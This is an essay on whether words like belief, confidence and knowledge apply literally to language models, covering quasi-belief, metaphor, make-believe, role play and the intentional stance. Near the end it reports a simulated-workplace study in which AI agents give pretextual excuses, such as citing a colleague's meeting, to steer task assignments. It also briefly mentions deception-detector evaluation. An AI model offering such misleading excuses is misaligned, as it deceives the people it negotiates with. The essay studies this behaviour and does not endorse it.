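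### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

García Rodríguez objects that Figdor assumes what she is supposed to prove. He imagines the last human being, who unknowingly lives among automata that look and act like people. The survivor reasons that since the others behave as he does, and his own behaviour comes from a mind, the simplest explanation is that theirs does too, but he is wrong. If he already knew that his neighbour had a mind, her behaviour could help him work out what she was thinking, but her similarity to him can't by itself establish that she has one.

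In the same way, the drift-diffusion model may reveal how a fly decides, if flies decide at all. Figdor herself writes that the experiment on mutant flies "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions".

Figdor replied in *Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain*. According to García Rodríguez's *Reply to Figdor* (2020), she answers that her argument rests on scientific practice, and that the analogy between people and flies only supports it. She points out that scientists routinely extend models to new cases, and says they can't be blamed for assuming that flies are doing something cognitive when they extend a model to them. García Rodríguez responds that he isn't blaming the scientists, who were never trying to find out how widely psychological words apply. Figdor is trying to find that out, so in his view she can't simply adopt their assumption.

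This is a good objection to inferring that flies decide, but a weaker one to a claim about what biologists mean. If the biologists who fit the model assume that flies decide just as people do, then they mean the word literally and in its ordinary sense, whether or not they are right. García Rodríguez says that such an argument only repeats its premise, but the premise is a factual claim about biologists that someone could check. A biologist may well assume that flies decide in some sense without having considered whether people decide in the same sense.

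The case for reading claims about language models literally has the same gap, because researchers can believe that models have a real property called "confidence" without having a view on whether it is the same property that people have.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a term for people who want to avoid the issue. He argues that the systems people chat with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. By his definition, a system quasi-believes *p* if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. He defines quasi-desires in the same way.

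Some philosophers offer the same condition as a theory of belief. Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether models have beliefs. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer, and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in some areas, but thinks they are consistent enough elsewhere to have many quasi-beliefs.

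The definition of quasi-belief doesn't exclude real belief, though "quasi" may suggest an imitation. A woman who takes an umbrella and tells her son it's going to rain is behaviourally interpretable as believing that it will rain, so she has a quasi-belief as well as a belief. Quasi-belief is therefore a single property that people and models can share. It remains open whether "belief", as researchers use it, names that property.

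Some researchers may well use "belief" in Chalmers's weaker sense, but his definition is no evidence that they do. He is proposing a way to use the word, which would be unnecessary if everyone already understood it that way. A paper can give "belief" this technical sense by adopting his definition, but the definition's existence doesn't give the word that sense in papers that use it without explanation.

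### What it means for a computer to know something

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have had a technical sense of "know" for distributed systems, in which several computers or processors work together by sending one another messages. Engineers who design such systems commonly say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows its packet of data has arrived and can safely discard its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990) made this usage precise in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*.

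They call one complete possible history of the system a run, *r*, and a moment in a run a point, (*r*, *t*). At each point a processor has a view, which depends only on its own history, including the messages it has sent and received. Processor *i* knows a fact φ at the point (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ is true at every point (*r*′, *t*′) where

*v*(*i*, *r*′, *t*′) = *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*).

In words, a processor knows whatever is true in every situation that it can't tell apart from the actual one.

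Suppose a sender transmits one packet over an unreliable line and the receiver acknowledges any packet it gets. After a minute, three situations are possible.

| Situation | Sender's view | Receiver's view | Does the sender know the packet arrived? | Does the receiver know it arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet lost | No acknowledgement | No packet | No | No |
| Packet arrived, acknowledgement lost | No acknowledgement | Packet | No | Yes |
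| Both arrived | Acknowledgement | Packet | Yes | Yes |

Without an acknowledgement, the sender can't tell whether the packet or the acknowledgement was lost, so it doesn't know that the packet arrived, even when it did. With the acknowledgement, it knows, because the only remaining possibility is that the packet arrived. But the receiver still doesn't know that the sender knows, because the receiver has the same information whether or not its acknowledgement got through.

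Another acknowledgement would fix that but leave the same problem one level up. Halpern and Moses use this to explain a puzzle about two generals who will attack only if each is sure the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about the other's knowledge, and the generals need every level, so no number of messages is enough. The technical sense of "know" makes it possible to prove this.

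A processor's "knowledge" in this sense clearly isn't what people ordinarily mean by the word. The processor knows everything that follows from its view, whether or not it could ever work it out, so if its view includes a 300-digit number, it knows that number's prime factors. Whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't, which is often not true of people. It needn't believe anything. Halpern and Moses write that there is "no unique 'correct' answer" to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and that different definitions suit different applications. Under one alternative definition, a processor knows only what is written in a designated part of its memory.

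Their definition has roots in the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's account of knowledge in terms of possible worlds, so their use of the same word isn't an accident. But nothing they prove depends on whether processors have minds, because their proofs use only the definition they state.

Research on language models is different in both respects. Kadavath and colleagues also define "I know" in a glossary, but then call a score misleading although it is about right by their own definition. Neither they nor other researchers who say that models know facts such as who directed *Fight Club* could be using Halpern and Moses's sense of the word. A model's weights might have come out the same if its training text had named the wrong director. If an analyst counts that as a possible situation, then in Halpern and Moses's sense the model doesn't know that David Fincher directed the film, however reliably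 it gives his name.

### Figdor's demand for a principled line

Figdor distinguishes two versions of the technical view. In the first, "decides" names something mental in people but only a pattern of behaviour in flies. In the second, "decides" as applied to flies names a thinned-out version of the human capacity, which she calls an "exsanguinated" (drained of blood) property. She asks defenders of either version for a principled way to draw the line that doesn't just assume the human case is the real one.

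Figdor points out that although a mantis shrimp's eyes are very unlike ours, we don't say that it sees only in some lesser sense. She doesn't object to explaining decisions in terms of behaviour alone, as long as the explanation applies to people too.

People associate deciding with things like agonising over a choice and regretting it later. Someone who says that flies have only a thin version of deciding must assume that such things are part of what deciding is. Figdor wants a reason to believe this, since many of these associations may only reflect how it feels for a human to decide.

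Her demand has no force against Halpern and Moses, because their definition draws the line. The knowledge it defines is in some ways far more than any human has, so a technical sense doesn't have to rank machines below people. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related criticism, that Figdor's list of options leaves out properties that differ from the human ones without being lesser. People may be able to echolocate, for example, though not in the way bats do. Because Figdor argues by elimination, leaving out such options weakens her argument.

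The demand is harder to meet for someone who says that "confidence" has a technical sense in papers that never define one. They have to say what other property the word names, and "whatever models have in place of confidence" doesn't do that.

One possible reason to draw a line between language models and animals is that the models learned their behaviour by imitating people. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this with an animal that shows signs of pain, which nobody supposes it learned by copying others in pain. In a language model, imitation is a rival explanation for behaviour that would otherwise suggest a mind. This argument doesn't assume that non-humans lack minds, since it concerns where the behaviour came from and would apply equally to a person reciting lines in a language they don't speak.

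But it is a reason to doubt the attributions, not to give them another meaning. When a parrot says "I'm hungry", its owner may doubt it, because the parrot says the same thing after every meal. If she says that the parrot isn't hungry, she is using "hungry" in its usual sense.

Rathkopf (2026), in *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, offers another explanation of why these words make people uneasy. A psychological description of a language model may be literally true and still mislead, because listeners also assume the agency, stability, reciprocity and accountability that usually accompany it in humans. A listener who hears that a chatbot deceived someone may conclude that it can be held to account. Rathkopf thinks researchers need shared ways of saying which of these assumptions hold for a model. If this is right, the technical view appeals partly because people want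 to disown a word's associations, which they can do without supposing that the word names a different property.

García Rodríguez suggests that the associations may not surround a fixed core. On his view, psychological categories work like the category of fruit. Apples are typical fruits. Blackcurrants are less typical because they are sharp, and cucumbers because they are not served as dessert, but both share enough with apples to count fully as fruits. Likewise, people may be typical decision-makers and flies untypical ones, although "decides" applies to both in the same sense. Figdor says this view is compatible with Literalism.

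García Rodríguez's view would also make it easy, perhaps too easy, to include language models among the things that decide. He leaves the list of relevant features open and requires only that a thing have some of them. His list includes flexible, complex behaviour and fitting the right mathematical models, and a chess program from the 1990s arguably had both. Unless we know roughly how many features are enough, we can't tell where "decides" stops applying.

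### Credences and "schmedences"

Keeling and Street say that scientists attribute credences to models, and not look-alike "schmedences". They count two states as the same kind if both play the same causal role in explaining what a system does. The states may be made of different things, as a pendulum clock and a quartz watch are both clocks. A credence could therefore depend on neurons in a person and on computation in a machine.

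As evidence that scientists think this way, they cite Ye and colleagues' comparison of models to students in an exam, who may choose the same answer yet "possess distinct degrees of uncertainty or comprehension".

That is very little evidence, because an analogy can hold between quite different properties. Physics teachers find it useful to compare voltage to water pressure, although voltage isn't pressure. Ye and colleagues wanted to show that a score leaves something out, and they could have made the same point with two cars that arrive at the same time with different amounts of fuel left. Their phrase "or comprehension" also blurs the comparison, since a student can fully understand a question and still be unsure of the answer. Even if they did have human credences in mind, they are one of a great many research groups.

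Still, they use "uncertainty" for both the models and the students, with no sign that its meaning changes. As a rough test, it usually makes sense to compare two things if a word names the same property in both. Nobody would say that a child is healthier than her diet, or that a quark is more colourful than a rose. But "the student is more confident than the model that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" sounds like a sensible claim, whether true or false.

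Researchers do compare people and models in this way. Park and colleagues conclude that models' self-knowledge falls below human standards, which would be a strange conclusion if they were measuring a different ability in models. Kumaran and colleagues start from an account of confidence in humans and animals and look for the same thing in models. Both studies are better evidence for Keeling and Street's claim than the students in the exam.

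The test can count against a technical sense but not against a metaphor, since someone can say that her printer is more stubborn than her husband without thinking the printer has a will. The test also shows only what speakers assume. Scientists may compare people and models on one scale and later discover that the scale was measuring two things.

### What would decide between one property and two

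Suppose psychologists discovered that a person's confidence always depends on how easily an answer comes to mind, and suppose nothing in a language model corresponds to this. Researchers who meant that models have the same state as people would have a reason to withdraw their claims. Those who used "confidence" in a technical sense could ignore the discovery, just as physicists who call some quarks "red" can ignore discoveries about red paint.

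Finding that a mental word picks out different properties in people and in models would not by itself settle whether the old claims about models had been false or had been about something broader all along. When people learn that a nugget is pyrite, they stop calling it gold. But when chemists found in the nineteenth century that jade is two different minerals, people went on calling both of them jade. For models, the answer would depend on what researchers had cared about. If they only wanted a state that tracks the chance of being right and controls whether a system answers, then ease of recall might be just the human way of having that state.

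Which differences matter also depends on what a belief is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs according to the viable theories that define belief by behavioural dispositions or by whether a system can be interpreted as believing. On the purest interpretive theory, a system believes whatever it can be interpreted as believing, so quasi-belief and belief are the same property. Other versions add background conditions. Representationalists hold that belief also depends on what goes on inside the believer, so on their view two systems could have all the same quasi-beliefs but different beliefs.

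Evidence about the role of these states can therefore support the claim that there is one property, but only together with a theory that defines belief by its role. Smolin and Wilder provide some of the most detailed evidence of this sort. They asked models for the same kind of decision in three forms: as a threshold ("act if the probability is above one third"), as a cost ("missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm") and as a bet at equivalent odds. Their formula for the chance that a model acts amounts to

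odds of acting = *k* × (odds of belief / odds at the threshold)<sup>β</sup>,

where *k* is a general readiness to act and β measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. Take *k* = 1 and β = 2. A model that believes something to degree 0.6 has odds of 1.5, and a threshold of one third has odds of 0.5. The ratio is 3, so the odds of acting are 9 to 1, or 90%.

Smolin and Wilder fitted this formula on two of their three subject areas, such as medicine and the game of Werewolf, and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even on a form of question left out of the fitting, but were much worse for weaker models. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

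They also had to restrict how the hidden number could affect the answers, because with enough freedom a single number can encode any behaviour, and a good fit would mean nothing. The restrictions come from decision theory. For example, a stronger belief that a patient is ill must never make the model less likely to order the test. A good fit under these restrictions is more informative than fitting a curve, because the number has to affect the answers in some of the ways a belief would.

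Researchers could ask people the same questions and test whether the same formula fits their answers. If it did, the argument would have the same form as Figdor's argument about flies, and Drayson's reply would apply. The fit would show that people and models share whatever the formula describes, but not that this is all there is to believing. Experiments like those of Kumaran and colleagues, which change a model's internal state and observe what it does, go further because they test for a cause as well as a pattern.

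Even a complete account of causes would leave a choice about how much detail to include in the role. Drayson recalls the philosopher Ned Block's warning that a description that is too specific excludes things that have minds, while one that is too loose includes things that don't. Requiring a believer to be able to say what it believes, for instance, would exclude babies. Someone who studies flight can count a bird's wing and a bat's wing as the same kind of thing, while someone who studies how limbs evolved counts them as different, and neither is mistaken. The word "wing" causes no confusion because everyone knows which differences it ignores. Researchers who call a model confident could be equally clear by stating which effects of human confidence they expect to find in the model and which they don't. Those effects could include declining hard questions, hedging, or changing an answer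 when new evidence comes in.

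## Metaphor, pretence and role play

A gardener who says her lawn is thirsty is using a metaphor. She invites her listener to compare the lawn to a thirsty person, but she doesn't think grass wants anything. A child who shouts "the floor is lava" is pretending, and anyone who joins the game has to stay off the floor. A theatregoer who says Othello believes his wife is unfaithful is talking about a character, and the actor playing him may not believe it.

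A researcher who says "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" might be using a metaphor, pretending, or describing a character. If it is metaphor or pretence, the researcher isn't claiming that the sentence is literally true. A researcher describing a character may mean it literally, but about the character rather than the network.

### Metaphor and as-if intentionality

The thirsty lawn comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it to explain intentionality, the way that mental states are about things. A thirsty person's desire is about water whatever anyone else thinks, and Searle called this intrinsic intentionality. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle held that the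 meaning of words rests on the more basic intentionality of minds. The lawn merely behaves as if it wanted water. This "as-if" intentionality isn't really intentionality, and Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists it separately from the derived kind.

The beliefs in an etiquette manual are a case of derived intentionality, and "GPT-4 encodes moral beliefs" might mean only that GPT-4 has beliefs in the same way. Searle also denied that running a program could be enough to give a machine a mind. If he was right, a model that merely runs a program can have beliefs only in the as-if sense.

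But Searle's contrast concerns which things have minds, and it doesn't settle what speakers mean. Someone who believes that lawns want water is speaking literally, but wrongly, when he calls a lawn thirsty. Similarly, a researcher who agrees with Searle about machines could conclude either that her colleagues are speaking metaphorically or that they are mistaken.

### Can a comparison carry a number?

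Suppose a paper describes a model as "70% confident, and better calibrated than last year's model". If this is a metaphor, a reader should be able to restate it as a comparison with a person.

The claim about calibration doesn't depend on such a comparison and can be literally true whether or not the models have minds. If each model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, and last year's got 50 right while this year's gets 68, the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 2.

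The phrase "70% confident" is harder to restate. "Something about the model resembles a person who is 70% sure" doesn't specify the resemblance. It can't be how often the model is right, because last year's model was also 70% confident and was right only half the time. It might be the confidence stated in the model's output, or how readily the model declines to answer, but a researcher who specifies either of these is making an ordinary factual claim. Unless she specifies something, there is no quantity to compare with the 68 right answers, so the claim about calibration makes no sense.

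A comparison can include an exact number if there is a rule for calculating it. When a forecaster says that it feels like −10°C outside, she means that bare skin loses heat about as fast as it would in much calmer air at −10°C, and a formula gives the number. Researchers could agree on a similar rule for comparing models to people. But a researcher who called a model "confident" under that rule would be using the word in a technical sense, and would no longer be leaving readers to work out how the model resembles a person.

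A sentence can lose something in paraphrase without being literal. "Juliet is the sun", for example, loses feeling and suggestion. But paraphrasing the sentence about the model loses the number used to calculate calibration. The metaphor reading therefore fits reports of measurements badly, though it may still fit looser remarks, such as that a model "struggled" with a task.

A word can also start as a metaphor and stop being one, as "current" did in talk of electricity. Constant use tends to cause this change, and Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and spreading. However, they also argue that these terms bring assumptions into research, for example that models must use natural language to reason. Dead metaphors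 rarely do that, so researchers who use these terms either still have the comparison with people in mind or mean the words literally.

### Make-believe about chatbots

Mallory developed his fictionalism to explain how people can learn things from chatbots if the outputs are meaningless. According to the leading theories of meaning, words mean something only if the speaker has certain intentions, follows social conventions, or stands in the right causal relation to what the words refer to. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so their words would be meaningless. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* defends this conclusion on the grounds that meaning requires a speaker's intentions. Mallory argues that the outputs are literally meaningless, but that users make believe that a character is speaking to them.

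He relies on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is a real object that determines what the players should imagine. Children playing with a doll, for example, should imagine a baby. A prop doesn't have to be made for that purpose, so an actor can stab Caesar with a banana. Props can also make things true in the fiction that nobody has thought about. Sherlock Holmes lived near Regent's Park because the real Baker Street is near it, whether or not Conan Doyle ever wrote so. Players can therefore investigate a fiction and be surprised by what they find.

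Sometimes people pretend in order to learn about the prop itself. Someone who says Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot wants to tell you where the town is. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) gives the similar example of using the hunter Orion to point out stars. Mallory thinks people often treat chatbots this way. A user who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" says something false, since Siri hasn't literally said anything, but the listener can ignore the pretence and still learn when the film is on.

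The main rival explanation is that users are deluded. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, which he took as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed the program was an intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone who cries at a play and would rather not be watched.

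Mallory's theory is about what chatbots say, and he sets aside whether the network has states that represent anything. To apply it to a research paper, we have to treat the measurements as props in a game of make-believe. The game can easily handle exact numbers, since it might have a rule that if "True" has an output probability of 0.75, everyone is to imagine that the model is 75% confident. This is close to the shorthand reading, on which "the model is 75% confident" means only that the probability is 0.75. But someone who is pretending uses "confident" in its ordinary sense and doesn't put the sentence forward as true.

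### Pretence in science

Make-believe could yield real knowledge of a language model. Mallory points out that some philosophers think science in general works through make-believe. On their view, a set of equations is a prop that specifies what scientists are to imagine. A physicist who wants to know how long a one-metre pendulum takes to swing back and forth may imagine that its string weighs nothing, though she knows it has weight. She calculates about two seconds, which is right for the real pendulum. Mallory suggests that people who make believe that a chatbot is a speaker can likewise learn about its inner workings, and through them about the world.

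Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that Mallory's view treats a chatbot too much like a pocket calculator. Mallory holds that we make believe that both answer our questions, and that a modern chatbot is just a more convincing prop. Williams and Bayne think the two differ in substance. They cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether statements were true. Shifting the activity one way made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting it the other way did the reverse. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots partly assert things, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today.

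That counts against Mallory's view of chatbots, but it counts less against the idea that researchers are pretending, because people can pretend something that happens to be true. For example, a boy can pretend that his mother is a spy without knowing that she really is one.

In a footnote, Williams and Bayne object to the comparison with science. They write that if all scientific models and theories are fictions in the same sense, the distinction between literal and merely fictional asserters "loses its grip". Psychologists also use models to describe people, so a person's confidence would be as fictional as a chatbot's, and calling the chatbot's confidence make-believe would not distinguish it from the person's.

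Mallory can reject the "if" on which the objection depends. The physicist doesn't assert that the string is weightless, but she does assert that the pendulum takes about two seconds. Scientists can still distinguish fiction from fact as long as they can tell which of their sentences they are asserting.

The reply also suggests a way to test the pretence reading. "The model is 75% confident" might be something researchers imagine on the way to a result, like the weightless string, or it might be the result itself, like the two seconds. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses coherent credences as a standard without assuming that the model has them, so they are like the weightless string. But when a paper presents a model's confidence as an experimental finding, with no sign of idealisation, it is natural to read the claim as an assertion.

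Pretence also comes more easily to users than to readers of research. A user types a question, gets a reply and can play along. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) describes an elaborate make-believe in which people even imagine what an artificial companion does when they aren't looking. Someone reading a table of calibration scores for thousands of trivia questions has little to play along with. Mallory could answer that make-believe can take very little imagination, since even using a calculator requires it. But if reading a calculator's display counts as make-believe, then reading any instrument probably does too, and calling a model confident would be no more of a pretence than saying that a phone's battery is at 40%.

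*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) describes a less innocent kind of pretence, "strategic pretence". To attract users, a company may write that its chatbot "understands" or "feels" without treating this as true, and withdraw the claim if anyone challenges it. The audience doesn't know that the company is pretending. The pretence depends on readers taking the words literally, because make-believe wouldn't impress them.

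### Shanahan on "knows" and "believes"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) advises researchers to be careful with words like "believes" and "thinks". Saying "my phone thinks we're in the car park" is harmless because nobody takes it literally. Shanahan thinks that researchers who write about a model's beliefs are likewise using a convenient shorthand for precisely defined mechanisms. But he warns that language models are now so convincing that readers may take the shorthand literally.

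Shanahan's main example is a question-answering system that correctly tells a user that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network inside it predicts which words are likely to come next, and Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing any geography. For example, "little" is the likely next word after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact. He accepts that a network encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda would be a figure of speech.

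Many readers took Shanahan to mean that a system that predicts words can never have beliefs. He rejects that interpretation in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). When he writes that language models don't "literally" have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for a model, even when it would be for a person who said the same thing. How literally a word applies, in his sense, is a matter of degree and depends on how many caveats the word needs.

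For Shanahan, the word "belief" applies best to someone who can check whether a pot is full of water and then change what they say. It suits a bare network poorly, a chatbot somewhat better, and a system that can see, use tools or control a robot better still. Williams and Bayne observe that most leading chatbots already process sound and video as well as text. By Shanahan's standard, researchers need fewer caveats than they did in 2022.

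### The character as the subject

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests a way to keep using words like "believes" without applying them to the network. A developer can turn a network into a chatbot by placing hidden text before the user's first message. Like the opening of a play, this text describes a helpful AI assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The network continues the script, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next.

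Suppose the network's training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and the chatbot says that France, who won in 2018, are the champions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot is playing a character who tries to tell the truth and who believes what a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have believed. The chatbot does not literally believe that France are the champions. "The model believes that France are the champions" becomes "the model is playing a character who believes that France are the champions". "Believes" keeps its ordinary meaning but now applies to the character. On this account, the network and the program that samples from it have no beliefs at all, "not even simulated versions".

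Describing chatbots in terms of role play helps distinguish between kinds of false answers. If a chatbot is making things up, its answers will vary widely when someone runs the same prompt many times. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, they will stay much the same. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also give each customer consistent answers, but it will lie about the car's age to the buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to the buyer who knows only the age. Someone can detect these lies by posing as both buyers and comparing the answers.

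However, Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as maintaining a range of possible characters rather than settling on one in advance. The range narrows as the conversation goes on. They compare the chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never chooses an object. If a user plays the game with a chatbot, asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well.

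The role-play account complicates claims about how confident a model is. If a model names Fincher in 40 of 100 runs, researchers who measure confidence by counting repeated answers will say it is 40% confident in that answer. On the role-play account, there may be no character who is 40% confident. Instead, 40 runs could each have a character who is sure it was Fincher, and the other 60 a character who is just as sure it was someone else. The account works much better for confidence that a chatbot states in words, because the statement is one of the character's lines.

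### Who is the actor?

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls an attribution "ironic" if the speaker doesn't intend it literally, as when a reader discusses what a character in a novel wants. It is "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely stand by it when asked, as when someone says that her boss is worried about sales. Many users may fall somewhere in between, or be unsure how literally they mean it. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries in which about a third said they had at some point believed that their chatbot was conscious. That is too many to dismiss delusion as a rare exception, but many other users could still be engaged in the make-believe that Mallory describes.

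Shevlin considers a stronger view than Shanahan and colleagues' own, on which models definitely have no mental states and talk of their beliefs is only a useful fiction. He objects that this attitude is hard to keep up. Novels don't try to make readers forget that the characters are invented, but companies design products such as the companion app Replika to seem like someone who cares about the user. This is a serious problem for advice to users but matters less for the meaning of research papers, since researchers mostly deal with scores and probabilities, though Ibrahim and Cheng maintain that even experts automatically attribute human traits to technology.

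Shevlin's other objection is that role play seems to need someone to play the role. We can predict what an angry character on stage will do because a real actor intends to portray anger. If there is no actor behind a chatbot's character, something else must explain why the character is so predictable. Shevlin considers a comparison with the Surrealist game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense even though nobody planned it. He thinks the comparison is fair for pretrained models, which drift between voices, but not for current assistants, which keep a steady personality while they search the web, take in new information and work with other systems.

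*Lessons from a Chimp* describes pretence as a cognitive capacity, the ability to simulate an identity other than one's own. If that is right, saying that a model is only pretending still attributes a mental capacity to it. Shanahan and colleagues can reply that they offer role play as a metaphor, which they admit is imperfect. They also wrote mainly about pretrained models and said the effect of further training was unclear. Mallory avoids the problem because on his account the user does the pretending, so the model needs no mind, just as a doll needs none to represent a baby.

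### Are the characters real?

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) propose that the character itself may have a mind. They argue from interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that attributing them explains and predicts well.

They first consider two friends playing Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her desire to keep order at court. But he can predict it just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants an enjoyable game and has an idea of what the Queen is like. Thinking about Roberta also works when she steps out of character to discuss the rules. The two players' minds explain everything, so there is no need to count the Queen's as a third.

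Keeling and Street think that nobody is in Roberta's position in a conversation with a chatbot. They reject the idea that the network is the player, because several copies or versions of a model may produce different parts of one conversation. They also cite early evidence that trained assistants produce text that makes little psychological sense when they are not in a dialogue with a user.

The user isn't simply playing both parts either, the way Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he is stranded on an island and befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him there, the two would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, because the ball never does anything to prove either of them wrong. A chatbot responds, so two users who expect it to refuse a request can both find out they were mistaken. Keeling and Street conclude that the character is the best candidate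 for a mind, though they call this only a plausibility case and don't defend interpretationism itself.

The contrast with Wilson is weaker support than it seems, because two spectators of the Dungeons & Dragons game could also test their predictions about the Queen, who has no mind of her own. The argument therefore depends on there being no player behind the chatbot's character, and the point about multiple copies is a weak reason to think so. Keeling and Street argue that a character can survive a switch between copies because the copies behave alike, but a player could presumably survive it for the same reason. The evidence from outside dialogues is more relevant, but there isn't much of it yet.

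What the role-play reading means depends on whether characters are real. If they are, "the character is confident" can be literally true of something that exists. Chalmers similarly holds that people are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, though he attributes only quasi-beliefs to it. If characters are fictional, the sentence is true only in a story, like "Othello believes that his wife is unfaithful", and the role-play reading becomes a kind of pretence about the character instead of the model.

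### Characters in research papers

In 2024, Keeling and Street argued that scientists mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models. In a later paper, they denied that the network has a mind. These claims are compatible, since scientists could be mistaken, or could be using "the model" to mean the character. People use such terms loosely enough to make the second explanation possible. Shanahan points out that people call both the bare network and the whole chatbot a "large language model", and Mallory notes that "ChatGPT writes poetry" uses the software's name for a character.

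Still, much of the research involves no character that a mental description could be about. Keeling and Street hold that a character's mind exists only while an actual conversation elicits it. But nobody was talking to an assistant when Kadavath and colleagues read P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from an extra output on a pretrained network.

Other studies compare separate conversations, as Park and colleagues did to test whether a model knows what it knows. If each conversation has its own character, they were comparing one character's answers with another's claims to knowledge. But their comparison tests self-knowledge only if whatever they took to have the knowledge exists in both conversations.

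A defender of the role-play reading could say that such papers describe a type of character. Just as "The emperor penguin lays one egg" is about emperor penguins in general, "GPT-4 prefers to refuse" might be about the assistant that appears whenever someone starts a conversation with GPT-4. This reading would fit Scherrer and colleagues' survey quite well, since they asked the same models each question several times and looked for a stable pattern.

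It fits less well when researchers want to separate the model from its roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, which makes it harder to tell what they believe. If a test casts a model as a dishonest trader, the script may make the trader's beliefs obvious, but the researchers want to know what the model believes apart from that role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) draws the same distinction in its title.

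The subtitle of *ANIMASK* (2026), "What the Model Contributes to Role Play in Simulated Story Worlds", also implies that a model adds something of its own to the roles it plays. Shanahan and colleagues, who describe chatbots as "role-play all the way down", could reply that whatever seems to be the model's own only belongs to another character, the default assistant.

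## The intentional stance and what researchers say they mean

People often predict what a chatbot will do by asking what it believes and wants. They can do this without deciding whether the beliefs belong to a network or to a character. Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. You treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

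### Predicting what an agent will do

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated a company in which four employees let their personal AI agents decide who will work on each of two tasks, a rollout and a review. Bob has to work on the rollout with either Alice or Carol, and the other woman will work on the review with Dan. Alice and Carol have each told friends in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment. Their agents have read these messages but have instructions not to reveal anything private.

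Suppose Alice's agent believes that joining the rollout means working with Bob, and wants to keep Alice away from him. If another agent proposes tossing a coin for the tasks, Alice's agent should refuse, since the toss might put her with Bob. The agents usually refused. In one of the two runs where they did toss a coin, the loser kept its claim to the review.

Attributing goals also seems to predict how a whole run ends. In 65 of 70 runs, both women's agents sought the review, and 54 of those runs ended without a workable division of the tasks. In the other five, only one agent did, and all five ended with both tasks properly staffed. But these aren't real forecasts, because the AI judge identified each agent's goal after reading that agent's messages from the whole run.

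A separate experiment is a fairer test. A colleague, George, asks whether Alice is free for a task at 4pm. Bob then proposes 4pm for the first rollout meeting because he has no other free time. An agent with the goal of avoiding Bob has a reason to treat George's request as fixed, while an agent without that goal should just move it. When the private messages didn't mention a wish to avoid Bob, Alice's agent usually offered to move George's task. When they did, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the task as its excuse in 8 of 10 runs. Three other models did so in no more than two, so you can't reliably predict which excuse an agent will use from its goal alone.

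*As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes the two other stances that Dennett contrasted with the intentional stance. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its physical makeup, and someone taking the design stance predicts it from what the system was designed to do. Nobody could predict what an agent will tell Bob from the state of the computer chips, and we can't learn much about George's task from knowing that the agent "was designed to be a helpful assistant" either.

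### A tool or a theory of belief

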